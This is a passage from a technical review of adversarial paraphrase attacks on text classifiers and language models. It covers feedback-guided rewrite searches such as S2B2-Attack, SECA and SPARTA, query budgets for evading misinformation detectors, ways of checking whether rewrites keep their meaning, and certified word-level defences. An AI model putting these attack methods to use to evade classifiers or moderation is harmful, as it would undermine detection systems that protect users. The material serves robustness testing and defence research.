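On AG News, the full attack beat blind paraphrasing by 17.8 points. Changing the generator alone added 5.7 points, and the search added the other 12.1. On IMDB, the search added 22.1 of the 24 points. Most of the difference between a weak and a strong sentence-level attack in this study therefore came from using feedback, not from better paraphrases.

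The order of the methods in these figures is probably right, but the exact gaps are uncertain. IMDB has only two labels, so choosing the rewrite with the lowest probability for the correct label succeeds exactly when the list contains a rewrite that the classifier gets wrong, and a label-based search through the same list would find that rewrite too. The gap of 11.8 points between those two searches must therefore come from different lists of candidates, perhaps longer ones. Moraffah and Liu kept the generator fixed, but apparently not the candidates, and they give a query limit only for S2B2-Attack. They also say the ablation had no similarity penalty, yet its success and similarity figures for S2B2-Attack are identical to those in the main comparison, which had one.

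### The price in similarity

A search that rewards only errors does nothing to preserve meaning. With the paraphraser, using probabilities instead of labels raised success on AG News by 7.1 points but lowered average similarity to the original from 0.588 to 0.558. The attacker can control this trade-off with the coefficient λ. When Moraffah and Liu raised λ from 0 to 2 in tests against RoBERTa, success fell and similarity rose. They recommend values of 0.5 or 1.

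With the penalty, S2B2-Attack's rewrites on AG News had a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for SCPN and 0.51 for SynPG. The score is computed automatically, though, and some of the published examples change the meaning. One restaurant review calls the quality of the chicken wings "bad", and the rewrite that the classifier labels positive calls it "mediocre".

The attack can also change more than sentence structure, because noise in the code can affect any aspect of a sentence. In one sports report, "slip down to third after the cross-country round" becomes "drop to third place following the cross-country round", which replaces words but keeps the order. The success rates above therefore measure resistance to free rewriting, which includes more than syntactic change.

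### What a query budget allows

Fifty rounds of 20 candidates come to at most 1,000 queries per text. Moraffah and Liu consider this practical because TextFooler, a well-known word-substitution attack, needs a similar number; they cite averages of 1,130 and 750. Someone testing their own classifier can easily run that many queries, but an outsider may not be able to. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion estimate in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) that social media platforms let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. They settled on a limit of 50 queries, which would allow S2B2-Attack two and a half rounds.

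TREPAT uses its queries more carefully. A language model rephrases each fragment of a text, and the program splits every rephrasing into separate local changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in" or "is resulting in" to "has caused". It then applies these changes step by step using beam search, keeping at each step the five versions that most reduce the probability of the correct class. Under the query limit, TREPAT did better than attacks that replace single words, especially on long news articles. Beam search can still require many queries. The word-level attack of Fazla and colleagues also uses it, and on one rumour-detection task it needed about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm.

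TREPAT saves queries partly by discarding changes that only add or only delete words, but this leaves out many of the rewrites that a syntactic test is meant to cover. Przybyła and colleagues explain that these changes often come from a rephrasing that moved part of the text, such as a clause moved from the end of a sentence to the front, and that making only half of the move does not preserve the meaning.

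An evaluator can allow 50 queries to see what an outsider might achieve in a day, but needs a much larger limit to see whether the weakness exists at all. Przybyła and colleagues compared attacks at 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, which is more informative than reporting a success rate at one arbitrary limit.

### Searches against newer models

Later researchers have applied the same ideas to models that produce more than a label. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that take a picture and a question and mark the part of the picture that answers it. Like S2B2-Attack, SPARTA adds Gaussian noise to a sentence's code and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that do the most damage. It makes this shift by reinforcement learning, with a second network that predicts how well each candidate will do. The update depends on whether the candidate does better or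 worse than predicted.

For 42.4% of questions put to one widely used system, SPARTA found a valid paraphrase that reduced the overlap with the correct region by at least 10%. Plain paraphrasing by a language model succeeded on 25.1% of questions. PAIR, in which a language model revises its own attempts using feedback, succeeded on 22.5%, so feedback alone did not guarantee a better search. However, PAIR did best on two of the six systems on a second dataset.

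*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to generate rewrites, but selects among them more strictly. It attacks models that answer multiple-choice questions. One model proposes rephrasings of a question, and the attack uses the target's probabilities to find those that make a chosen wrong answer more likely. A second model rejects any that are not equivalent to the original, and the best of the rest become the starting points for the next round. Within 30 trials, this produced a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation on 80.3% of questions for Llama-3-3B and 36.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

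The unaltered questions, also tried 30 times each, produced such an answer 48.2% and 10.2% of the time. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so repeating a question uncovers errors even without rewording it. Without this control, a tester will blame the rewording for failures that would have happened anyway.

Many commercial services return no probabilities, but an attacker can construct a graded score to guide the search. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested models that answer a question from a supplied document, and rewrote only the question. They adapted the SECA attack so that another language model scored each answer on five criteria and the total guided the search. On documents that contradict common knowledge, this version turned 70.3% of GPT-5-mini's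 faithful answers into unfaithful ones, compared with 41.7% for the PAIR attack. The study covers small, fast models, and its results may not carry over to larger ones that reason before answering.

Sharma and colleagues also ran two searches on open models, both with the same feedback and the goal of making the model respond "Unable to answer". The search that swapped synonyms succeeded 0–10.7% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, while SECA, which rewrites the whole question, succeeded 14.6–60.7% of the time. The goal affected what the searches found. With this goal, 56.4% of SECA's successes were refusals, hedges or claims of insufficient information, compared with 22.7% when the judge's score guided the search.

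### Training a generator to find failures

All these searches start afresh with every text. The alternative is to search once, while training a paraphraser that can then rewrite new texts. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphraser with a reward proportional to the drop in the classifier's confidence, and no reward if the rewrite failed automatic checks of meaning and grammar. The trained model produces a rewrite in milliseconds, and their test counts an attack as successful if any of 48 candidates fools the classifier. The paraphraser also learned to soften sentences by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at either end, until the researchers banned this. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, used a similar reward, with a bonus when the original and the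 rewrite imply each other.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, applied this approach to factual questions. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write varied paraphrases that keep the meaning. In a second stage, a paraphrase received no reward if it changed the meaning or if the target model still answered correctly. Otherwise, the reward was higher the more the paraphrase differed from the others and the more serious the error was. The target during training was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, but the paraphrases also worked on models not used in training. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of the questions in one collection that it had originally answered correctly. With five, it failed on at least one paraphrase for 26.0% of those questions.

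Training made the paraphraser better both at preserving meaning and at finding rewrites that cause failures. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, a single paraphrase from the untrained paraphraser made Llama-3.1-8B fail 34.0% of the time, and one from the trained version 55.1%. A failure counts only if the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and the share of paraphrases that did so rose from 64.7% to 87.5%. Dividing the failure rates by these shares gives a rough failure rate among valid paraphrases, which rose from 53% to 63%. More than half of the 21-point gain therefore came from preserving meaning more often, and the rest from finding harder rewrites.

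## Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

If a test includes rewrites that change the meaning, the attack's success rate counts the tester's labelling mistakes along with the model's mistakes. Suppose an attack shortens "A clumsy ending ruins the film, although the cast works hard" to "The cast works hard." A sentiment classifier that now answers "positive" is right, but a test that keeps the old label records an error. Yu and colleagues left such rewrites out of their test.

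Such cases get into published benchmarks. One task in *Adversarial GLUE* is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Wang and colleagues show a pair of questions about learning mixed martial arts (MMA), originally one at age 26 and the other at 24. A syntactic attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The classifiers then labelled the questions equivalent. The benchmark counts that as a failure, although both questions now mention the same age.

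Checking every rewrite by hand is expensive, so testers usually begin with automatic measures and show people only what remains.

### Similarity scores

The most common check uses sentence embeddings, the kind of vectors that SCPN's filter compares. If an encoder turns the original into u and the rewrite into v, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The tester rejects any rewrite that scores below a threshold.

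Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely moving its vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants. One says that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", and their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so a threshold of 0.97 would reject the harmless change and accept the reversal. The encoder in this example is SONAR, which Zinkovich and colleagues also use in SPARTA, so SPARTA's penalty for moving away from the original code may do little to prevent a stray negation. Short sentences can also score as highly similar when one negates the other, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) shows with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

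BERTScore compares sentences word by word, but it has a similar weakness. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which researchers damaged sentences step by step. Scores from BERTScore and related measures fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation. BERTScore probably also misses changes in meaning caused by reordering, which is a more serious problem for syntactic rewrites. For example, "The critic mocked the director" and "The director mocked the critic" mean different things, but every word in one has an exact match in the other.

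*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many word-substitution attacks use to check that meaning is preserved. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of a news item with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. A tester also cannot copy a threshold from another study. Morris and colleagues needed 0.98 with this encoder before people agreed that synonym swaps preserved the meaning, while Zinkovich and colleagues settled on 0.825 with a newer encoder and whole-sentence paraphrases.

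### Grammar, perplexity and label filters

Grammar checkers and perplexity measure the quality of the rewrite alone. Perplexity is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of n words it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})).

Grammatical error counts and perplexity are measured without comparing the rewrite to the original, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning passes. Lei and colleagues give an example from CLARE, a word-level attack that fills gaps with a language model. A restaurant review complained that the quality of the food "has really plummeted", and CLARE changed the verb to "soared". On these reviews, CLARE added only 0.08 grammatical errors per text and its rewrites had much lower perplexity than TextFooler's, but people judged that only 49.8% of its successful examples kept the original sentiment.

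Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool detected an average of 0.97 errors per item.

Lei and colleagues tried to check the label directly. They trained one language model on the texts of each class, then compared how probable each model found a newly inserted phrase b. Their filter computes

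R = L(b | original class) / max L(b | any other class)

and rejects the phrase if R is below 1. A model trained on positive reviews should find "soared" more probable than one trained on negative reviews, so the filter should catch CLARE's mistake. With this filter, Lei and colleagues' own attack kept the sentiment in 77.1% of successful examples. However, less than 40% kept the full meaning. That may be enough for a sentiment test, but not for entailment, where a lost detail can change the answer.

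The filter also learns from the same kind of labelled data as the classifier under test. If both associate a harmless phrase with the wrong class, the filter will discard the examples that expose the classifier's weakness. The filter is also harder to apply to a syntactic rewrite, because it scores a new phrase against the unchanged text around it, and restructuring a sentence may leave no text unchanged.

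### Language models and people as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zinkovich and colleagues tested this on 310 pairs they had labelled by hand. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-32B recognised 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of the pairs it accepted were valid. Adding detailed instructions, a similarity threshold and a check on capitals and final punctuation raised the share of accepted pairs that were valid to 67%, but lowered the share of valid paraphrases recognised to 85%. Some of the errors concerned format, since the researchers counted a paraphrase with a missing full stop as invalid. Others concerned meaning, as when the models accepted a riddle about a component that is "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish" as a paraphrase of "the sauce".

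Two studies from 2026 had better results. Sharma and colleagues compared their automatic judge of equivalence with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) filtered paraphrases with a language model and an entailment classifier, and human annotators agreed with more than 92% of the results on each of four datasets. The paper's findings also held when several language models had to approve each paraphrase. Attacks probably make a judge's task harder, because a search for failures tends to collect the invalid rewrites that the judge overlooks.

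People's judgements of whether a rewrite keeps its meaning depend on the question they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the changes preserve the meaning, and requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28. To measure validity in the strict sense, the tester should instead show people only the altered text and ask them to label it.

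Human ratings also need a baseline, because raters make mistakes on unaltered texts too. Pfründer and colleagues gave their 349 raters a mix of original statements and rewrites, and about three raters judged each text. The researchers finished this check before analysing which rewrites had fooled the classifier. But the raters compared each text with only a three-sentence summary, so a rewrite could lose any detail missing from the summary without getting a lower rating.

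### How *Adversarial GLUE* filtered its examples

Wang and colleagues combined automatic and human checks on a large scale. They used 14 sources of adversarial examples: five word-level attacks, three syntactic attacks, two methods that add distracting text, and four collections written by people or from their templates. The word-level and syntactic examples went through four steps:

1. Attack three surrogate classifiers, which stand in for the models that the benchmark will later test. These were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
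2. Keep an example only if it also fools the two classifiers for which the attack did not design it.
3. Remove word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed, and keep the sentence-level examples with the highest BERTScore.
4. Show each remaining example to five annotators. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

Only about 10% of the generated examples survived. Wang and colleagues say that the other 90% changed the meaning or misled annotators, but their own breakdown for the word-level attacks contradicts this. On the sentiment task, step 2 removed 61.5% of examples and step 3 another 16.0%, so annotators saw only 22.5%. They approved a little under half of those, and 29–42% of the examples they saw on the other four tasks. The 10% is therefore the yield of the whole procedure, and the annotators' approval rate was several times higher.

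Step 2 may also have lowered the validity of the examples that reached the annotators. When a rewrite changes the correct label, good classifiers should all change their answers, so the rewrite passes the transfer test. Human checking can't remove every such case, since the MMA question is among Wang and colleagues' examples from the finished benchmark.

The table compares the two families of attack by the share of successful attacks that survived all the filters, averaged over the three surrogates.

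| Task | Five word-level attacks, average | TextFooler | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 5.6% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 9.5% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 5.4% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Equivalent questions (QQP) | 5.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

On average across the tasks, 7.4% of SCPN's examples survived, compared with 7.2% for the word-level attacks. The comparison is imperfect because step 3 differed between the two families, and Wang and colleagues don't break down SCPN's results by step. On every task, annotators also agreed with one another at least as much about SCPN's examples as about TextFooler's. These results give no reason to think that syntactic rewriting is less valid than word-level attacks.

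### How many synonyms are synonyms

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning, because a synonym for one sense of a word may not fit another. Chiang and Lee checked how often attacks use synonyms that match the intended sense, beginning with PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" fits. WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend", and PWWS doesn't distinguish between the two senses. Among 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items, about 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense.

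Other attacks look for words with similar embeddings or use BERT to generate candidates. TextFooler's method produces 30 candidates for a word. On average, 0.22 of these were synonyms in the right sense, and 27 had no relation to the original word in WordNet. BERT's suggestions occasionally included antonyms. WordNet is a strict standard, and some unlisted words would be acceptable in context. Even so, the results explain how TextFooler could produce an example found by Morris and colleagues, in which a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

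The largest test with human readers confirms that many substitutions change the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and business reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Readers gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. The rates for individual attacks ranged from 55.4% for CLARE, close to what Lei and colleagues found, to 87.5%. The number of changed words made no difference to validity, so limiting changes doesn't ensure that the label stays the same. SCPN's 77.1% for film reviews is well within the range for word substitution, although it comes from different texts and readers.

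TextFooler did well in this test, at 85.9%, but annotators for *Adversarial GLUE* approved only 37% of the TextFooler sentiment examples they saw. The second figure should be lower, because the benchmark required four of five people to agree and had already selected examples that fooled three classifiers. TextFooler also often keeps the sentiment while damaging the rest of the meaning. Readers in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave it 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

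Stricter checks can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed that its changes preserved the meaning, and added a grammar check. Success against BERT on one set of film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on four other datasets it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Some of the rejected examples may have been valid, since high thresholds reject good rewrites as well as bad ones. TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than that of an older genetic algorithm because its checks were looser. Under identical checks, the older search did slightly better.

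### What readers notice

An attacker whose text must reach human readers has a further problem, because a valid text can still look odd. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they found least clear, but 25.5% of the clearest.

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people the original and TextFooler's version side by side, with the changed words highlighted. Readers rated only 9.8% of customer reviews and 17.1% of film reviews "very close" to the original. Changes to names stood out most. In one review, TextFooler changed cables imported "from the us and china" to cables imported "from the us and porcelain". Wrong word endings and stray foreign words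 had no clear effect of their own, though only 22 texts contained foreign words. When three people rated the same customer review, they all chose the same point on the five-point scale only 7% of the time.

Both studies cover only word-level attacks, so they don't show whether readers would notice a clean change from active to passive, although it leaves fewer odd words to notice. An attacker spreading spam or false news needs text that reads naturally, but someone testing a classifier for weaknesses can accept some odd wording as long as the text's correct label stays the same.

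### Correcting a success rate

Take the earlier example, in which a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack breaks 36 of the 90, a success rate of 40%. If people give the original label to 75% of the 36 successful examples, 27 failures are genuine. The corrected success rate is

0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30,

or 27 out of 90, and accuracy under attack rises from 54% to 63%.

This calculation works only if the tester measured validity on the successful examples. Suppose instead that an attack makes one rewrite for each of 100 correctly classified texts, and that 75 of the rewrites are valid. The classifier changes its answer on 40. If it gives the correct new label in 20 of the 25 invalid cases, only the other 20 changes are failures. Multiplying 40% by 75% would give 30%, when the true rate is 20%. This error grows as the classifier gets better at following real changes of meaning.

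The corrected figure is also an estimate. With 100 labelled examples, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 27% to 33%. Mistakes by the readers matter as well. If there are two labels and readers choose the wrong one for 11% of texts, as they did for Dyrmishi and colleagues' unaltered reviews, the true validity v satisfies

0.75 = 0.89v + 0.11(1 − v),

which gives v = 0.82 and a corrected success rate of 33%.

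An attack that stops at its first success may stop at an invalid rewrite, even when a valid one further down the list would also have fooled the classifier. Multiplication removes the invalid success but doesn't count the valid one that the search never reached. If resources allow, testers should check validity during the search and continue after each rejected rewrite.

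## What a word-level defence promises and where the promise ends

Since no search for adversarial examples can prove that a classifier is safe, designers of defences start from a perturbation set, which contains all the altered texts that the classifier should withstand, and try to make it give every one of them the correct label. In a word-level defence, these texts differ from the original only in their choice of synonyms. Let S(w) be the permitted synonyms of a word w, including w itself. For a text x made up of the words w_1 … w_n, the basic set is

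B(x) = {w′_1 … w′_n : w′_i ∈ S(w_i) for every position i}.

If three words in a sentence have four permitted forms each and the others have only one, B(x) has 4³ = 64 members. For a long review, B(x) is far too large to check one member at a time, and the main families of defence differ in how they deal with this.

### One code for each group of synonyms

The simplest approach is to remove the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) does this with an encoder that replaces each word with a code for its group of synonyms. To form the groups, a program goes through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in a space of word vectors. If any of these neighbours have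 codes, the word takes the code of the nearest neighbour that has one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the same code to the neighbours that still lack one. The classifier trains on the encoded texts in the usual way.

The perturbation set is

{x′ : E(w′_i) = E(w_i) for every position i}.

If "film" and "movie" share a code, and so do "ruins" and "spoils", then "ruins the film" and "spoils the movie" are the same input to the classifier and must get the same label. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only swaps within a group of words that share a code, and the groups can't simply be expanded to include every synonym. When Jia and colleagues considered merging all words connected by a chain of synonyms, they found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Smaller groups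 avoid this but separate some close synonyms, which an attacker can still swap.

Even so, encoding works well against substitution. On IMDB film reviews, it raised an LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 2.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%.

### Training on substitutions

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes what the classifier learns from. Ideally, it would solve

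min_θ Σ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y),

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is the loss (a measure of error) and the sum runs over the training texts. The inner search finds the most damaging substitutions for each text, and the outer step adjusts the weights to cope with them.

Searching B(x) at every training step is slow, so researchers take shortcuts. Wang and colleagues ran PWWS once on the training data to generate adversarial examples equal to 10% of the training set, then retrained each classifier with them. The LSTM's accuracy under PWWS rose only from 2.2% to 3.6%. BERT's rose from 40.7% to 52.2%, compared with 89.3% for synonym encoding. Each classifier had trained on only a tiny part of B(x), and the attack could find new examples in the rest.

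Other methods alter the word vectors instead of the words, because the gradient then shows which change will raise the loss. If X is the matrix of a text's word vectors, the perturbation set is a ball around it:

{X + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

A third version, region-based training, lets each word's vector move to any weighted average of its synonyms' vectors, Σ α_j φ(s_j), where φ(s_j) is the vector of synonym s_j and the weights α_j are non-negative and add up to 1.

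The size of the ball matters. FreeLB, a common method of this kind, moves δ in several steps towards a higher loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Li and colleagues removed the pull-back, so δ can move up to tα in t steps of length α, and the number of steps sets the size of the region. With 30 steps, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose to 51.5%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary FreeLB and 19.1% without a defence. Accuracy on unaltered texts did not fall. Under BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a language model, accuracy was 41.8%, slightly below the 43.9% for ordinary FreeLB. None of these methods gives a guarantee, since training tries only a few points in the set.

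### Carrying intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation covers every combination of synonyms an attacker may choose at once, by calculating the range of values that each number in the network can take across them. Jia and colleagues adapted the technique from image classification. Their set of allowed substitutes for a word w, S(w), contains up to eight of its near neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart.

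As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an attacker can replace "film" with "movie" or "picture", and that the network represents "film" as (0.2, 0.6), "movie" as (0.4, 0.5) and "picture" as (0.3, 0.9). The smallest box containing these points spans the interval [0.2, 0.4] for the first number and [0.5, 0.9] for the second.

Next comes a linear layer, in which one unit computes z = 2v_1 − v_2 + 0.4. In general, a unit with weights a_j, bias b and inputs in the intervals [l_j, u_j] has an output between μ − r and μ + r, where

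μ = Σ a_j (l_j + u_j)/2 + b and r = Σ |a_j| (u_j − l_j)/2.

Here μ = 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.3 and r = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so z lies in [−0.1, 0.7]. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into [0, 0.7]. If the network's final score is 1 minus this value, the score lies in [0.3, 1.0]. A score above zero means "positive", so this range certifies that none of the permitted words can change the label.

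The interval is wider than it needs to be. The three words actually give z = 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The value −0.1 belongs to the corner of the box at (0.2, 0.9), where there is no word. This slack can build up from layer to layer, so a final interval that includes both labels doesn't prove that an attack exists. To keep the intervals narrow, Jia and colleagues trained the network to minimise

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max,

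where L_max is the highest loss that the intervals allow and κ sets its weight. The network also learned to transform the word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without that step, the researchers could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

The tests used IMDB reviews and a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same filters to every short run of consecutive words. After normal training, a genetic algorithm that searched for substitutions cut the network's accuracy to 7.9%. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2%, and interval training raised it to 75.0%. With interval training, the certificates covered 74.2% of the reviews. The attack gives an upper limit and the certificates a lower one, so the network's true accuracy over all permitted substitutions lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the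 1,000 reviews tested. Interval training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

### Voting over random synonyms

Interval methods need a formula for every operation in the network, and their bounds are too loose for large models such as BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's answers. Their perturbation set is

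{x′ ∈ B(x) : x′ differs from x in at most R words},

and they set R to the length of the text, which gives B(x) again.

The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a text, replaces each word w in each copy with a random member of a set P(w), and returns the most common label. P(w) contains up to 100 of the nearest words that a chain of synonyms connects to w. Let g(x, c) be the probability that a random copy gets the label c. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the random copies change only to the extent that P("film") and P("movie") differ. Ye and colleagues measure the overlap in the worst case as

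q(w) = min_{w′ ∈ S(w)} |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|.

They take the R words with the lowest overlaps and calculate Q = 1 − Π q(w), where Π denotes the product over those words. No text in the perturbation set can change any g(x, c) by more than Q. At worst, the attacker lowers the correct label y by Q and raises the runner-up c by Q, so the label is safe if

g(x, y) − g(x, c) > 2Q.

Suppose an attacker can change two words, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then Q = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, and the lead must be more than 2Q = 0.29. A vote of 80% to 20% has a lead of 0.60, which is enough for a certificate, but a vote of 60% to 40% has a lead of only 0.20. Because the smoothed classifier estimates these shares from random samples, the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

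In a long review, even small differences would multiply. Twenty words with an overlap of 0.95 each give Q = 0.64, which no vote can overcome. The method works because most overlaps can be exactly 1. If a chain of synonyms has fewer than 100 members, P(w) is the whole chain for every word in it, so swapping one for another doesn't change the vote. Smoothing gives these words the same protection as synonym encoding.

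The table shows results on IMDB for all four families.

| Defence | Classifier and attack | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym encoding | LSTM, PWWS | 2.2% | 77.3% | – |
| Training on PWWS examples | LSTM, PWWS | 2.2% | 3.6% | – |
| FreeLB without pull-back | BERT, TextFooler | 10.3% | 45.3% | – |
| Interval bound propagation | CNN, genetic algorithm | 7.9% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
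| SAFER | BERT, TextFooler | 20.1% | – | 87.35% |

The figures can be compared reliably only within a row, because the studies used different synonym lists and different limits on the attacks. For example, an undefended BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% in one study and 20.1% in another.

A certificate can fail to apply even to a word-substitution attack, because a real attacker has no reason to keep to the defender's synonym list. When Li and colleagues attacked SAFER on IMDB with TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 39.5%, less than half the certified figure. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the attacker and defender used different synonym lists, so many of the altered texts were outside the perturbation set. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of the random copies instead of counting votes, which gives an attacker more information. To isolate the effect of the list,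 they compared SAFER's accuracy on AG News with access to the attacker's synonyms (46.6%) and without it (31.8%).

### Nine words in a new order

With a syntactic rewrite, a longer synonym list doesn't help. Take the sentence that SCPN turned from "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Both versions have nine words:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
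|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | there | is | no | pleasure | in | watching | a | child | suffer |
| Rewrite | in | watching | the | child | suffer | there | is | no | pleasure |

The original and the rewrite have different words at every position. For B(x) to contain the rewrite, "in" would have to be a synonym of "there", "watching" of "is", "child" of "pleasure", and so on. If the classifier treats the comma as a separate unit, the two versions also differ in length. The rewrite is therefore outside the perturbation set, and a certificate for the original does not cover it.

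The same mismatch affects the defences that offer no certificate. Synonym encoding replaces the words with codes but leaves the codes in the new order. Wang and colleagues state that they ignore rephrased sentences when they treat texts with similar word vectors as similar in meaning. In adversarial training, a large enough ball around the original word vectors would contain the rewrite, but it would also contain a great many unrelated nine-word sequences.

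A defender can compute a separate certificate for the rewritten sentence, and that certificate covers all the sentence's synonym versions. This helps check rewrites a tester already has, but it doesn't protect against the next sentence structure an attacker tries.

### Why a missing certificate is not an error

A classifier can be right about texts that its certificate doesn't cover. One of the models Jia and colleagues trained is a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors of a text and ignores their order. For this model, the SCPN rewrite only changes "a" to "the", which shifts the average by a ninth of the difference between those two vectors. Moving the "although" clause to the front of "A clumsy ending ruins the film, although the cast works hard" keeps the same words, so the model's output doesn't change. If the model is certified for a sentence, it is therefore also correct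 on every reordering of that sentence, although B(x) contains none of them.

A bag-of-words model gets this protection by ignoring word order, so it can't tell who mocked whom in "The critic mocked the director". That loss may be small in sentiment analysis. With interval training, the bag-of-words model kept 70.5% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 75.0% for the CNN.

A CNN lies between the two extremes. If its filters cover three words at a time, it processes the original sentence about the child as seven three-word runs. Five of them also appear in the rewrite, apart from the changed article. The rewrite replaces the other two, "no pleasure in" and "pleasure in watching", with "child suffer there" and "suffer there is". If the network then averages the filter outputs, the rewrite may have little effect. LSTMs and BERT use more of the word order, but a reordering won't necessarily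 mislead them.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often defended models withstand attacks that their certificates don't cover. It tested them on texts where an attack that shuffles several consecutive words had fooled an undefended classifier. SAFER's certificate doesn't cover any change of order, yet SAFER labelled an average of 80.0% of these texts correctly across three datasets and two kinds of classifier. With BERT, CISS, another defence against substitution, correctly labelled 88.0% of the reordered Amazon reviews but only 24.8% of the reordered IMDB reviews. The protection that word-level defences give against reordering therefore varies widely and can't be predicted from their certificates.

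These results are limited evidence about syntactic rewrites. The attack chose its texts by testing them on the undefended classifier, and a search directed at SAFER itself would probably have done more damage. Shuffling consecutive words also often spoils the grammar or the meaning. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the successful examples with the originals, it judged only 53–63% of the shuffled texts similar in meaning, depending on the dataset. Moving a whole clause is a different kind of change, and testing whether a defended model withstands it requires an attack that uses real syntactic rewrites.

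### Robustness to a linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the usual definition of robustness is too narrow for language. They call that definition local discrete robustness. Suppose that a text has l words and that x is the sequence of their vectors. A model f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in 𝓔(V)^l ∩ Ball_ε(x).

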